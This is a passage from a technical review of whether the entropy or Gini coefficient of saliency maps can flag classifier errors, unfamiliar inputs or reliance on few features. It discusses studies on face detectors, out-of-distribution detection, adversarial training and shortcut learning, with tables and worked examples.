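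Each network misclassified about 40 of the 1,112 test scans, enough to calculate a rough AUROC for map entropy as a detector of errors. But entropy would miss some of what Sharma describes, because a map centred off the lesion can be as compact as one centred on it. Telling them apart would require an outline of the lesion. Correct "no tumour" predictions may have scattered maps because there is no lesion to highlight, yet the networks identified this class most reliably. Sharma also says that the wrong predictions with scattered maps had high class-probability entropy, so a map score might mostly flag scans that low confidence already flags.

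### Face detectors with lower map entropy

In *Improving Model's Focus Improves Performance of Deep Learning-Based Synthetic Face Detectors*, Piland, Czajka and Sweet (2023) trained networks to tell photographs of real faces from computer-generated ones. They measured the entropy of each picture's class activation map, a forerunner of Grad-CAM. The maps were 7 × 7 grids, which have a maximum entropy of 3.89 nats. With ordinary training, the average was about 3.65 nats, the entropy of a map spread evenly over about 38 of the 49 cells.

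They compared this with CYBORG, an earlier training method that uses regions people marked as important for judging the faces. CYBORG penalizes the mean squared difference between the network's map and the human one. The average entropy fell to 3.30, or about 27 effective cells, compared with 3.0, or about 20, for the human maps. The guided networks were also better detectors, which raised the question of whether lower entropy caused the improvement or was only a side effect.

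Piland and colleagues added the entropy of a network's saliency maps to its training objective in three ways. The first trained the network to match the average entropy of human maps, without using any information about where people had looked. The second minimised entropy. The third minimised the logarithm of entropy, which multiplies the gradient by $1/H$ and so makes it smaller when the entropy $H$ is above 1 nat. They trained ten networks with each objective on 1,821 faces and tested them on 700,000. The synthetic test faces came from six generators, only one of which had supplied training faces.

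| Addition to ordinary training | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.561 |
| Match the human maps (CYBORG) | 0.636 |
| Match the average entropy of the human maps | 0.710 |
| Minimise the logarithm of the entropy | 0.731 |
| Minimise the entropy | 0.758 |
| Match the human maps and minimise the logarithm of the entropy | 0.775 |

AUROC in this table measures how well a detector separates synthetic faces from real ones, not how well a score separates the detector's errors from its correct answers. Training to match one average number from the human maps worked better than training to match the maps themselves. This is good evidence that training for concentration can help on unfamiliar data, at least for a task where the clues may be small local flaws.

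Across the 60 networks, AUROC rose as entropy fell, but only until entropy reached about 2.0 to 2.5 nats, or 7 to 12 effective cells. Only direct minimisation produced networks with entropy below 2, and these generally did worse and varied more between runs. The best single network also came from direct minimisation, but its entropy was around 2.0. Piland and colleagues suggest that too low an entropy ties a network to accidental features of the training data.

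The study's correlation is across trained networks, not across images. Each of the 60 points pairs one network's average entropy with that network's AUROC over the whole test set. Using entropy to flag single predictions would require knowing whether, within one network, wrong answers have higher map entropy than correct ones. The study doesn't make that comparison, and wrong answers could instead have lower entropy. For example, a detector with low average entropy might make most of its mistakes on faces where a small irrelevant mark receives nearly all the attribution.

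*TriGuard* (Mahato, Poudel and Dhungana, 2025) also compared whole networks. Across five architectures and three sets of small images, it correlated the entropy of Integrated Gradients maps with adversarial error, the error rate after an attacker slightly alters the images. Higher entropy went with lower adversarial error (r = −0.45), which appears to contradict the view.

The result is hard to interpret, though, because entropy differed mostly by dataset. It was between 4.2 and 5.1 for handwritten digits (MNIST) and between 7.3 and 7.4 for colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The photographs have more input values to spread attribution over, and they lack the digits' black background, which gets no attribution when the baseline is black.

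The error column also looks wrong. It lists an adversarial error of 0.00 per cent on CIFAR-10 for a network that classified only 57 per cent of the unaltered photographs correctly. An attack designed to cause errors can hardly remove the existing ones. The column may hold accuracy under attack, which Mahato and colleagues say they recorded. In that case the correlation would support the view instead.

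Their training penalty penalised the entropy of the gradients of the training loss, but the entropy of the Integrated Gradients maps unexpectedly rose. For a small network on the digits, it went from 4.47 to 5.29 nats. Penalising the entropy of one kind of map doesn't guarantee that another kind becomes more concentrated.

### Denser gradients on unfamiliar pictures

Research on detecting out-of-distribution images provides evidence about single inputs. *GAIA* (Chen, Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts from the intuition that a well-trained network attributes its answer to a clear region of a familiar object but produces a messy map for an object it wasn't trained on. It examines the gradients inside the network that attribution methods use, rather than computing the entropy of the maps.

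Each grid of values in a convolutional layer is called a channel. For each value $A_{ij}$ in a grid of size $W \times H$, the method called GAIA-Z takes the derivative of the top class's score $S_c$ and counts how many derivatives are not zero:

$$d = \frac{1}{WH}\,\left|\left\{(i,j) : \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}} \neq 0\right\}\right|$$

The method computes the density $d$ of non-zero gradients in each channel of the chosen layers, then takes the square root of the sum of the squared densities. This score is high when most gradients are non-zero. Familiar images produced many exact zeros and unfamiliar ones far fewer, so a high score marks an input as out-of-distribution. Chen and colleagues connect this to attribution by arguing that if the derivative for a feature is zero throughout, changing the feature has no effect on the network's output, so a reliable method must give it zero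 attribution. Fewer zeros therefore mean that more features receive some attribution.

Counting non-zero values is a crude measure of sparsity because it ignores their size. A map with shares (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) has a density of 1, the same as a map with four equal shares, but its normalized entropy is only 0.12. A map with shares (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) has a density of 0.5 and a normalized entropy of 0.50. The first map is therefore denser than the last under GAIA-Z, but more concentrated when measured by entropy. GAIA-Z's success is thus evidence that unfamiliar inputs involve more of the network's internal features, which is close to the scatter view but doesn't establish it for entropy.

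A second version, GAIA-A, measures abnormally large channel weights rather than spread. It takes the absolute value of each channel's average gradient, which Grad-CAM uses as a weight. It combines the outputs for all classes and divides by the square root of the corresponding average at the last layer.

Chen and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes, and tested them on unfamiliar pictures of house numbers, other objects, scenes and textures. They also tested a network trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, on unfamiliar pictures of plants, scenes and textures. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random unfamiliar picture as stranger than a random familiar one. The table gives averages over the unfamiliar sets.

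| Training data and network | Top class probability | Best other baseline | GAIA-Z | GAIA-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 0.895 | 0.950 (KNN) | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet40 | 0.890 | 0.929 (KNN) | 0.967 | 0.966 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet34 | 0.743 | 0.818 (ReAct) | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet40 | 0.771 | 0.804 (KNN) | 0.903 | 0.934 |
| ImageNet, BiT-S | 0.793 | 0.934 (ASH) | 0.869 | 0.919 |

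KNN uses the distance to the nearest training examples, and ReAct and ASH trim the network's activations before computing a score. GAIA-Z did much better than these baselines, which date from 2023 or earlier, on the small photographs. With ResNet34 on CIFAR-10 and a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of the familiar pictures, it wrongly accepted 3 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, compared with 26 per cent for ASH and 51 per cent for the top class probability. On ImageNet both versions of GAIA did worse than ASH, though Chen and colleagues point out that ASH needs careful tuning and GAIA needs none.

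GAIA-Z's results varied widely between the unfamiliar sets behind these averages. On ImageNet, it had an AUROC of 0.979 for textures, the best of any method, but only 0.842 for plants, where the top class probability reached 0.876. With WideResNet40 on CIFAR-100, it scored 0.734 against 0.778 for the top class probability when the unfamiliar pictures came from TinyImageNet and showed objects much like CIFAR's own. A texture fills the frame and has no object to single out, which alone might make its gradients dense. If so, part of the score reflects the kind of picture rather than the network's uncertainty.

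The signal also came from deep in the network. On ImageNet, the last block of layers alone gave GAIA-Z an AUROC of 0.869, while the first block, nearest the pixels, gave 0.496, which is no better than chance. Success in the last layers therefore doesn't clearly imply that a score computed on a pixel map would work. Chen and colleagues also report that GAIA does worse on vision transformers, for which existing attribution methods are poorly suited. Their tests cover only unfamiliar inputs, so they don't show whether dense gradients can be used to identify a network's mistakes on familiar ones.

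### Removing the features with the most attribution

*Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (Jha, Raj and colleagues, 2019) describes an older method that turns attributions into a confidence score by testing what happens when important features are removed. The score is designed to need only the trained network, without training data, held-out data or several copies of the model. If small changes to an input often change the label, we should have little trust in that label. An image has too many pixels to try changes at random, so the method uses attribution to choose which pixels to change.

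It first computes the attribution $A_j$ of every feature $x_j$ for the predicted label, usually with Integrated Gradients and a baseline of zero. It then gives each feature a selection probability

$$P_j = \frac{|A_j / x_j|}{\sum_k |A_k / x_k|}$$

and creates altered copies of the input by setting features to the baseline with these probabilities. The network classifies each copy. The confidence is the fraction of copies that keep the original label, so if 930 of 1,000 copies do, it is 0.93. The probabilities sum to one, so taken literally the rule changes about one feature per copy. The paper's own illustration masks the top 0.2 and 4 per cent of the attribution. In that illustration a photograph of a yawl, a kind of sailing boat, keeps its label when the masks are applied. With a sticker designed to make the network answer "banana", many of the masked copies go back to "yawl".

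Jha and colleagues divide by $x_j$ to estimate how sensitive the output is to a small change in the feature. With a zero baseline, $A_j/x_j$ is the average gradient along the path from the baseline to the input. They treat this as an approximation of the local gradient, which requires dropping a second-derivative term. The approximation can fail badly. In the Integrated Gradients example, where the output levels off, the ratio at $x = 2$ is 0.5 but the local gradient is 0. The ratio can still help in choosing which features to remove, because removing a feature is not a small change.

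They trained a network on MNIST's handwritten digits and gave it letters (notMNIST) and pictures of clothes (FashionMNIST). Confidence exceeded 0.85 for 70 per cent of the digits, 26 per cent of the letters and 19 per cent of the clothes. A threshold at 0.85 would reject most of the unfamiliar pictures, but also 30 per cent of the digits. Confidence and accuracy both fell as they rotated the digits by up to 50 degrees. On MNIST and ImageNet, most adversarial pictures received low confidence, whether the attack altered pixels across the picture or added a visible patch. DeepSHAP, which approximates SHAP values, gave slightly better results on the letters and clothes than Integrated Gradients, and plain gradients did worst.

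Most of these results are plots of how many inputs fall below each confidence level, and they don't include an AUROC for errors. In the reviews on NeurIPS's page for *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (2019), one referee asked how well the score would identify misclassified examples. After the authors replied, the referee still found it unclear whether the method beat Platt scaling, which fits a small model on held-out data to turn a network's outputs into calibrated probabilities, and added that people usually have such data in practice. Another referee doubted that Integrated Gradients maps are sparse on ImageNet, as opposed to digits on a black background, and so doubted that attribution would narrow the search much. That referee also warned that an attacker who knew about the method could manipulate the attribution map too. Jha and colleagues hold that attacking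 a model and its confidence measure together is harder than attacking the model alone.

Contrary to the scatter view, the confidence score of Jha and colleagues is sometimes higher for a prediction with a more scattered map. Suppose two predictions each lead the rival class by 1.0, and the rival would lead by 0.2 if all the features were at the baseline. In the first prediction, a single feature contributes the whole 1.2. Removing it reverses the label, so the confidence is 0. In the second, ten features contribute 0.12 each. This map has higher entropy, but removing any one feature leaves a lead of 0.88, so the confidence is 1. Jha and colleagues also report that wrong decisions on unfamiliar and adversarial inputs often depend on a small, concentrated set of features. Their experiments support using attributions to detect unreliable predictions, but not the idea that unreliable predictions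 have scattered maps.

### Entropy and Gini as error scores

Few studies seem to use the entropy or Gini coefficient of a map directly as an error score for single predictions. Opoku and Banahene (2026) include such a test in *Signed Evidence Flow*, although their model is a logistic regression on tabular data, not a neural network. They used three public datasets, on diabetes (768 people), heart disease (270) and blood donation (748), and repeated the test over 50 random splits into training and test data. Each column's attribution is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average.

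In each split they kept only the more confident half of the predictions and asked which score best ranked the remaining errors. This is a demanding setting for a second signal, but a useful one, because errors made with high confidence are the ones that confidence is worst at catching. Two of the scores were attribution entropy and a Gini-style measure of spread, with high scatter counted as high risk. The third was low confidence itself. The fourth was their own measure, conflict, which compares the total evidence for the predicted outcome, $S^+$, with the total against it, $S^-$:

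$$C = \frac{2\min(S^+, S^-)}{S^+ + S^-}$$

Conflict is 0 when all the scores have the same sign and 1 when the positive and negative scores cancel out. Unlike entropy, it depends on the signs of the scores. For example, (3, 2) and (3, −2) both have an entropy of 0.673 nats, but their conflicts are 0 and 0.8.

| AUROC for errors | Diabetes | Heart disease | Blood donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution entropy | 0.524 | 0.384 | 0.580 |
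| Gini-style spread | 0.505 | 0.391 | 0.590 |
| Low confidence | 0.591 | 0.692 | 0.664 |
| Conflict | 0.640 | 0.729 | 0.571 |

Entropy and Gini spread identified wrong predictions less well than confidence on all three datasets, even though keeping only the confident half had already removed much of the variation that confidence relies on. They were close to chance on diabetes and below chance on heart disease, where the wrong predictions tended to have more concentrated attributions, possibly because one extreme value can push a linear model to a confident answer that the rest of the patient's data doesn't support. Reversing the entropy score on heart disease would give an AUROC of 0.616, still lower than that of confidence. Opoku and Banahene give no margins of error for these AUROCs, and the heart-disease set is small, so the exact values deserve little weight.

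They also didn't test whether combining entropy with confidence improves on confidence alone. For images, the nearest evidence concerns attention maps. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) found only a slight positive relationship between the maps' entropy and the number of glimpses a network needed to classify a picture correctly.

Even conflict, the best score on two of the three datasets, went with fewer errors on a bank-marketing dataset. There, the confident predictions with the most conflict had an error rate of 0.7 per cent, and those with the least had 17.6 per cent. Opoku and Banahene therefore recommend checking on held-out, labelled cases whether a high score goes with more errors before using it to choose predictions for review. Entropy needs the same check, because sending the most scattered cases in the heart-disease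 data to a doctor would have picked out mostly correct predictions.

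## The view that concentrated attribution shows reliance on few inputs

A high Gini coefficient means that a few features receive most of the attribution. On the view discussed here, the network's prediction also depends on those features and would hardly change if the others did. This claim is about how the network works, so it could be true of both correct and incorrect predictions.

People who accept the claim can still disagree about whether concentration is good. Chalasani and colleagues think it is, and give the example of a loan decision, where customers and regulators want simple reasons. If many barely relevant columns influence the model, any short list of reasons leaves out part of the decision. But a concentrated map can also be a warning, because a model that depends on one feature has nothing to fall back on when that feature fails. The feature may also be a shortcut, like the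 header words in the newsgroup classifier.

Whether reliance on few inputs is a weakness depends partly on what can go wrong with the input. Suppose one model returns $x_1$ and another returns the average of ten features, including $x_1$, and all ten features equal 1. The Gini coefficients of their saliency maps are 0.9 and 0. If every feature falls by 0.1, both outputs fall by 0.1. If a faulty sensor sets $x_1$ to 0, the first output falls to 0 and the second only to 0.9. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each feature gives the first output a standard deviation of 0.1 and the second about 0.03. The concentrated model is no worse when all features shift slightly together, but it is more sensitive to a large change in $x_1$ alone and to independent noise. This comparison assumes that all ten features are equally informative, and the case for concentration is strongest when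 most features carry little information.

### Why adversarial training shrinks the weights of weak features

In adversarial training, a network learns from training examples that an attacker has altered, within fixed limits, to raise the network's loss as much as possible. Chalasani and colleagues let the attacker change each feature by at most $\varepsilon$. They analyse a one-layer network with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Its score is the weighted sum $w \cdot x$, and its loss is $g(-y\,w\cdot x)$, where $g$ is convex and never decreases. Logistic regression is one such model.

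The worst attack on a weighted sum is easy to find. It moves each feature by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the score of the true class, and the loss becomes

$$g\left(\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 - y\, w \cdot x\right)$$

where $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Every weight now has a cost of $\varepsilon |w_i|$, whether or not its feature is useful.

The benefit of a weight depends on the strength of its feature, $a_i = \mathbb{E}[y x_i]$, which measures how well the feature agrees with the label on average. (The feature's zero point is halfway between its averages for the two classes.) For a feature that has a positive weight and is independent of the other features once the label is known, the expected change in the weight during one training step satisfies

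$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta w_i] \le \bar{g}'\,(a_i - \varepsilon)$$

with a learning rate of one. Here $\bar{g}'$ is the average slope of the loss, which is never negative. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, a feature with a strength of 0.05 has a bound of $-0.05\,\bar{g}'$, so its weight shrinks. A feature with a strength of 0.3 has a bound of $+0.2\,\bar{g}'$, and its weight grows if it is still small. In ordinary training $\varepsilon$ is 0, so small weights on both features grow.

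When a weak feature's weight is exactly zero, the attacker gains nothing by moving the feature, and the weight grows at the rate $\bar{g}' a_i$. Once the weight is above zero, the attack works again and the weight shrinks, so training tends to hold the weights of weak features close to zero instead of removing them.

Adversarial training resembles the older technique of $\ell_1$ regularization, which adds a multiple of $\lVert w \rVert_1$ to the loss, but the adversarial term sits inside $g$. Its effect on the weights is therefore proportional to the slope $\bar{g}'$, which is large early in training and falls as the model fits the data, whereas the effect of the $\ell_1$ penalty stays constant.

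Shrinking the weights also concentrates the map. For a one-layer network with output $F$ and baseline $x'$, Chalasani and colleagues show that Integrated Gradients reduces to

$$\text{IG}_i = \left[F(x) - F(x')\right]\frac{(x_i - x'_i)\,w_i}{\sum_j (x_j - x'_j)\,w_j}$$

A feature with a weight near zero gets almost no attribution. Adversarial training of these models is also provably the same as ordinary training with a penalty on unstable attributions. This supports the favourable view of concentrated attribution, since adversarial training makes the maps both more concentrated and less sensitive to small changes in the input.

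The theorem describes the expected change in a one-layer network during one training step. It doesn't describe the final weights or cover deep networks. If features depend on each other, it bounds only a weighted average over the group of dependent features. Neighbouring pixels are strongly dependent, so the theorem can't show which pixels in a patch lose their weight.

### Changes in Gini and accuracy on five datasets

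Chalasani and colleagues then tested whether deep networks behave the same way. They trained convolutional networks on the MNIST digits, the Fashion-MNIST clothes and the CIFAR-10 photographs, and logistic regressions on two tabular datasets, one of mushrooms and one of spam email. The table compares adversarial training with $\ell_1$ regularization, with all figures relative to ordinary training. The Gini changes are averaged over individual test examples, and the accuracy drops are measured on unaltered test data.

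| Dataset and attribution method | Gini change, adversarial | Accuracy drop, adversarial | Gini change, $\ell_1$ | Accuracy drop, $\ell_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Integrated Gradients | +0.06 | 0.8% | +0.004 | 0.4% |
| MNIST, DeepSHAP | +0.06 | 0.8% | +0.007 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Integrated Gradients | +0.06 | 4.7% | +0.008 | 3.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, DeepSHAP | +0.08 | 4.7% | +0.003 | 3.4% |
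| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | +0.081 | 0.57% | +0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom, Integrated Gradients | +0.06 | 2.5% | +0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase, Integrated Gradients | +0.17 | 0.9% | +0.15 | 0.1% |

Adversarial training raised the Gini coefficient on all five datasets. The two attribution methods gave similar increases on the digit and clothing datasets, and almost identical average coefficients for the logistic regressions, so the effect doesn't seem to be specific to Integrated Gradients. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy, from about half a per cent on CIFAR-10 to nearly five per cent on Fashion-MNIST.

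The trade-offs are not directly comparable because the attacks differed in strength. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 1.0 on CIFAR-10. On a scale from 0 to 1, a limit of 1.0 would let the attacker turn any photograph into any other, so the CIFAR-10 limit presumably refers to a scale from 0 to 255. That would make the attack much weaker than the one on MNIST, which may partly explain why the trade-off on CIFAR-10 was small.

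On the tabular data, $\ell_1$ regularization concentrated the maps about as well as adversarial training did, as the formula for one-layer networks would suggest, but it had little effect on the image data. Chalasani and colleagues conclude that in deep networks, concentrated attribution is not necessarily related to having few large weights. A deep network's high Gini coefficient therefore doesn't indicate how sparse its weights are, and any claim about which inputs the network depends on needs separate evidence.

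### One prediction and a whole dataset

The claim that a model relies on few inputs can refer to one prediction or to all of them. A model with ten features might use only one for each prediction, with a different feature for each of ten equally common kinds of case. Every map would then have a Gini coefficient of 0.9, but the model as a whole would rely on all ten features, and the average of its maps would have a coefficient of 0. In the newsgroup classifier, a milder example, the word "Posting" could dominate only the predictions for messages that contained it, about a fifth of the training set.

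To measure importance across a dataset, Chalasani and colleagues suggest averaging each feature's absolute attribution over all examples. If each map is first scaled to shares, the Gini coefficient of the average map cannot exceed the average of the individual maps' coefficients. A concentrated average map therefore implies that individual maps are typically concentrated, but the reverse does not follow. The increases in the table are averages of individual coefficients, so they describe typical predictions and do not show how many features the model uses overall.

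The data's encoding can also raise the Gini coefficient for single predictions. The mushroom dataset has 22 categorical columns, which are encoded as 120 features, one for each possible value of a column. Each mushroom has one value per column, so only 22 features are active for each mushroom. With a baseline of zero, the inactive features get no attribution, like MNIST's black pixels, so even a model that used all 22 columns equally would have a coefficient of 1 − 22/120, or 0.82, for each prediction. The highest possible value is 0.99, so the increase of 0.06 in the table is at least a third of the possible increase. Adding up the attribution within each column before computing the coefficient would remove this artefact.

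A single map can also be concentrated because of the input values. A linear model that weights two features equally gives the input (5, 0.1) attribution shares of 0.98 and 0.02, with a Gini coefficient of 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5. The map correctly shows that the first feature accounts for nearly all of this output, but the model would respond just as strongly to the same change in either feature.

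### Editing the map and retraining the network

A saliency map's Gini coefficient can rise without any change in the network. In *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, Gong, Dou and Farnia compare two ways of getting a concentrated gradient map for the same photograph. The original map had a Gini coefficient of 0.416. Sparsifying it afterwards, which suppresses the weaker values, raised the coefficient to 0.715. The unedited gradient map from an adversarially trained network reached 0.700, so the Gini coefficient alone barely distinguishes editing the map from training the network differently.

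To tell them apart, Gong and colleagues use the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), with the most relevant parts removed first. In its standard form, the test removes parts of the picture in the order the map ranks them and records the network's output $f$ after each removal. If $x^{(k)}$ is the picture after $k$ removals, the score after $L$ removals is

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\right]$$

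A high score means that the output falls quickly because the important parts are near the top of the map's ranking. Suppose removing the three top-ranked parts one at a time lowers the class probability from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.3 and then 0.2. The drops from the original probability, including 0 before any removal, are 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, which average 0.425. If removing parts in a second map's order lowers the probability only to 0.85, 0.8 and 0.7, that map's score is 0.0875. Gong and colleagues report such scores relative to that of the simple gradient map. If the first map here is the gradient map, the second has a relative fidelity of 21 per cent.

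For the photograph tested, sparsifying the saliency map reduced its relative fidelity to 17.2 per cent. The sparsified map made the network appear to rely on few pixels, but removing pixels in that map's order had only about a sixth of the effect of removing them in the original map's order.

The adversarially trained network scored 100 per cent, but this appears to follow from the definition. Its map is a simple gradient map, so the ratio compares that map with itself. The score shows that nobody edited the map, but the AOPC itself, not the ratio, measures whether removing a few top pixels would change the network's answer.

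Gong and colleagues also extend the explanation of why adversarial training concentrates maps to deep networks, as an approximation for small attacks. If every pixel can move by at most $\varepsilon$, the attack raises the loss by about

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \delta \cdot \nabla_x \mathcal{L} = \varepsilon\, \lVert \nabla_x \mathcal{L} \rVert_1$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\delta$ the change to the picture. Training against the attack therefore penalises the sum of the absolute gradients. A smaller sum doesn't in itself mean a higher Gini coefficient, because halving every gradient leaves the shares alone. But this penalty pushes equally hard on large and small gradients, which tends to remove the small ones first. Taking 0.5 from gradients of 3 and 1, for example, raises the larger share from 75 to 83 per cent. The approximation has limits in practice.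 When Gong and colleagues added the penalty directly to ordinary training, the maps stayed unstructured.

They then trained networks on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with several penalties and penalty strengths. Besides the Gini coefficient, they report DiffROAR. This test removes the most important pixels from one copy of the dataset and the least important from another, then compares how well new networks learn the classes from each copy. A higher score means that the map ranked informative pixels above uninformative ones. Each score averages nine removal fractions, from 10 to 90 per cent, and three random starts. The elastic net in the table penalises both absolute and squared gradients, and the group norm penalises patches of pixels together.

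| Training | Gini | DiffROAR (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.465 | 1.81 | 89.0 |
| Absolute gradients, strength 0.01 | 0.567 | 2.95 | 90.5 |
| Absolute gradients, strength 0.05 | 0.620 | 2.12 | 84.1 |
| Absolute gradients, strength 0.10 | 0.655 | 1.97 | 78.9 |
| Elastic net, strengths 0.01 and 0.05 | 0.574 | 3.24 | 87.7 |
| Group norm, strength 1.00 | 0.527 | 0.40 | 83.8 |

A mild penalty on absolute gradients improved the Gini coefficient, DiffROAR and accuracy. Stronger penalties kept raising the Gini coefficient, but DiffROAR and accuracy both fell. With the group norm at full strength, the maps were more concentrated than after ordinary training but ranked the pixels much less informatively. Added concentration therefore only sometimes went with better maps, and choosing a network by its Gini coefficient alone would have meant choosing the least accurate one in the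 table.

The favourable view of concentrated attribution has better support from their artificial dataset, where the parts of each picture that distinguish the classes are known. Adversarial training with the elastic net raised the share of highlighted pixels that fell on those parts from 16 to 31 per cent, and the share of those parts that the map covered from 44 to 66 per cent. However, more than two thirds of the highlighted pixels still fell elsewhere.

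### Two inputs that always agree

Two functions can give the same output on every real input and still differ in how concentrated their attributions are. Suppose a dataset has two columns that are always equal, such as the same temperature recorded twice. The functions $x_1$ and $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ then give the same output for every row, so no test on such data can tell them apart. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients assigns the first function's output entirely to $x_1$, so its map has a Gini coefficient of 0.5. It splits the second function's output evenly between the two columns, so that map has a coefficient of 0.

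Which of the two functions training produces depends on details that have little to do with the task. A penalty on the sum of squared weights favours the average, because that sum is 0.5 for weights of ½ and ½ but 1 for weights of 1 and 0. The $\ell_1$ penalty is the same for both, since their absolute weights add up to 1. Adversarial training doesn't favour either function, because the adversarial loss in the formula of Chalasani and colleagues depends only on $\lVert w \rVert_1$ and $w \cdot x$, which are the same for both. In these cases, the random starting weights may determine how concentrated the map is.

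SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee define it, gives both functions the same even map. Revealing either column also reveals the other, so the first one revealed gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives each column half. Integrated Gradients depends on the formula the model computes, but this form of SHAP credits any column that could have supplied the information. Programs that approximate SHAP often fill in missing features independently, which for the first function would assign all the credit to $x_1$.

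Removing one column does distinguish the two functions. If both columns equal 1 and the test sets $x_1$ to 0, the first function falls to 0 and the second to ½. But the test uses an input on which the columns disagree, which never occurs in the data. Whether the difference between the functions matters depends on whether such an input could occur later, for example if one thermometer broke. Removing pixels from a photograph raises the same problem, because a picture with grey holes is unlike anything in the training data, and the output may drop for that reason alone. DiffROAR avoids this by training new networks on the altered pictures. But a new network may learn from cues that the original one ignored, so the test measures the information in the pixels more than the original network's use of them.

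The Gini coefficient measures only how concentrated a saliency map is, so testing whether the model relies on few inputs still requires removing inputs and rerunning the model. For example, suppose a model returns the larger of two inputs, which are 1 and 0.9. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives all the attribution to the first input, so the map is as concentrated as possible. But setting that input to 0 lowers the output only from 1 to 0.9, because the model then returns the second input.

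Keeping only the first input leaves this output at 1, so that input is sufficient for the prediction. It is not necessary, because removing it barely changes the output. A concise explanation needs a small set of sufficient features, but the worry about fragility concerns necessary ones, so reading the concentrated map as a sign of fragility would be wrong here.

Duplicates also make "few inputs" ambiguous. If a model's inputs were a hundred equally weighted copies of one column, its map would be perfectly even although the model depends on a single measurement. The same can happen with photographs, as with the snow behind the wolves, because neighbouring pixels are nearly copies of each other.

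### Shortcuts and valid cues

Even if removing features confirms that a model depends on only a few, those few may be the right ones or a shortcut. The simplest experiment in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) puts a shortcut in a known place. The network has to tell whether a picture contains one cross or two. In the training pictures, a small box appears in the bottom left corner if there is one cross and in the bottom right if there are two. In the test pictures, the corners are swapped. An ordinarily trained network learned to use the box, and its AUROC on the test pictures fell to about 0, the worst possible value.

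A map that marks only the box has the same Gini coefficient and entropy as one that marks only a cross of the same area. If each is a single compact patch, their spatial variance will be similar too. None of these measures can identify the network that fails, though swapping the corners did so immediately.

Viviano and colleagues tested whether the location of the attribution would reveal a shortcut. They built two chest X-ray tasks in which an irrelevant feature correlated with the disease. For an enlarged heart, the feature was the hospital source, and 90 per cent of the sick patients in the training set came from one of two collections. For pneumonia, it was the direction from which the X-ray was taken. The test set reversed both correlations. An ordinary network's AUROC on the heart task was then 0.70, compared with 0.93 when training and test data had no such correlation. On the pneumonia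 task it was 0.20, compared with 0.76.

They then tried to steer the networks towards the relevant region, a central circle for the heart task and expert-drawn boxes for pneumonia. "Masked" training shuffled the pixels outside the region. ActDiff penalised differences between the network's internal responses to the shuffled and original pictures. A third method trained a second network to tell those responses apart, and trained the first to make them indistinguishable. GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons penalised gradients outside the region. Overlap in the table is the area shared by the region and the most highlighted pixels, divided by the total area they cover together. The maps are input gradients, and the results are averages over ten random starts.

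| Training | Heart, AUROC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUROC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Second network | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Better performance on the reversed data did not reliably come with better-placed attribution. On pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUROC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the overlap fell slightly. GradMask had the highest overlap, but its AUROC was no better than chance. On the heart task, masked training had the best AUROC but slightly less overlap than ordinary training. Some of these differences are small, and the masked networks varied a lot between starts. The attribution method also matters. With Integrated Gradients, masked training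 on the heart task raised the overlap from 0.33 to 0.38 instead of lowering it.

A plausible explanation for the result is that a network that learns a pattern inside the region can still respond to similar patterns outside it. A shortcut may also lie inside the region, where the masks do not remove it. Viviano and colleagues caution that their datasets were small and the reversals severe. But overlap and performance were associated in the experiment with the crosses, so location can be informative when the shortcut occupies a separate place.

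Viviano and colleagues did not test the Gini coefficient directly. For each picture, they highlighted as many pixels as the region contained, which removes differences in concentration and leaves only differences in location. The Gini coefficient ignores location, so it is based on even less information.

Gong and colleagues report a related result for photographs of birds. They trained a network to match records of where experts had looked, which raised the overlap between the top 5 per cent of its saliency map and the top 5 per cent of the experts' gaze from 33 to 51 per cent. Attribution is easier to explain to experts when it falls in the places they consider important, but in this case accuracy fell from 67.6 to 65.0 per cent.

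### Attribution during a motorway manoeuvre

In *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) tracked the concentration of attribution over time to study how dangerous people find an automated car's behaviour. They showed 2,164 people short video clips from 105 scripted motorway events, such as a car ahead braking hard, and collected 141,628 ratings of the most dangerous moment in each clip. From these ratings they estimated a continuous curve of perceived risk for each event, then trained a neural network to predict the curve from speeds, distances, accelerations and similar cues. On events the network had not seen, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.81 with the estimated curves.

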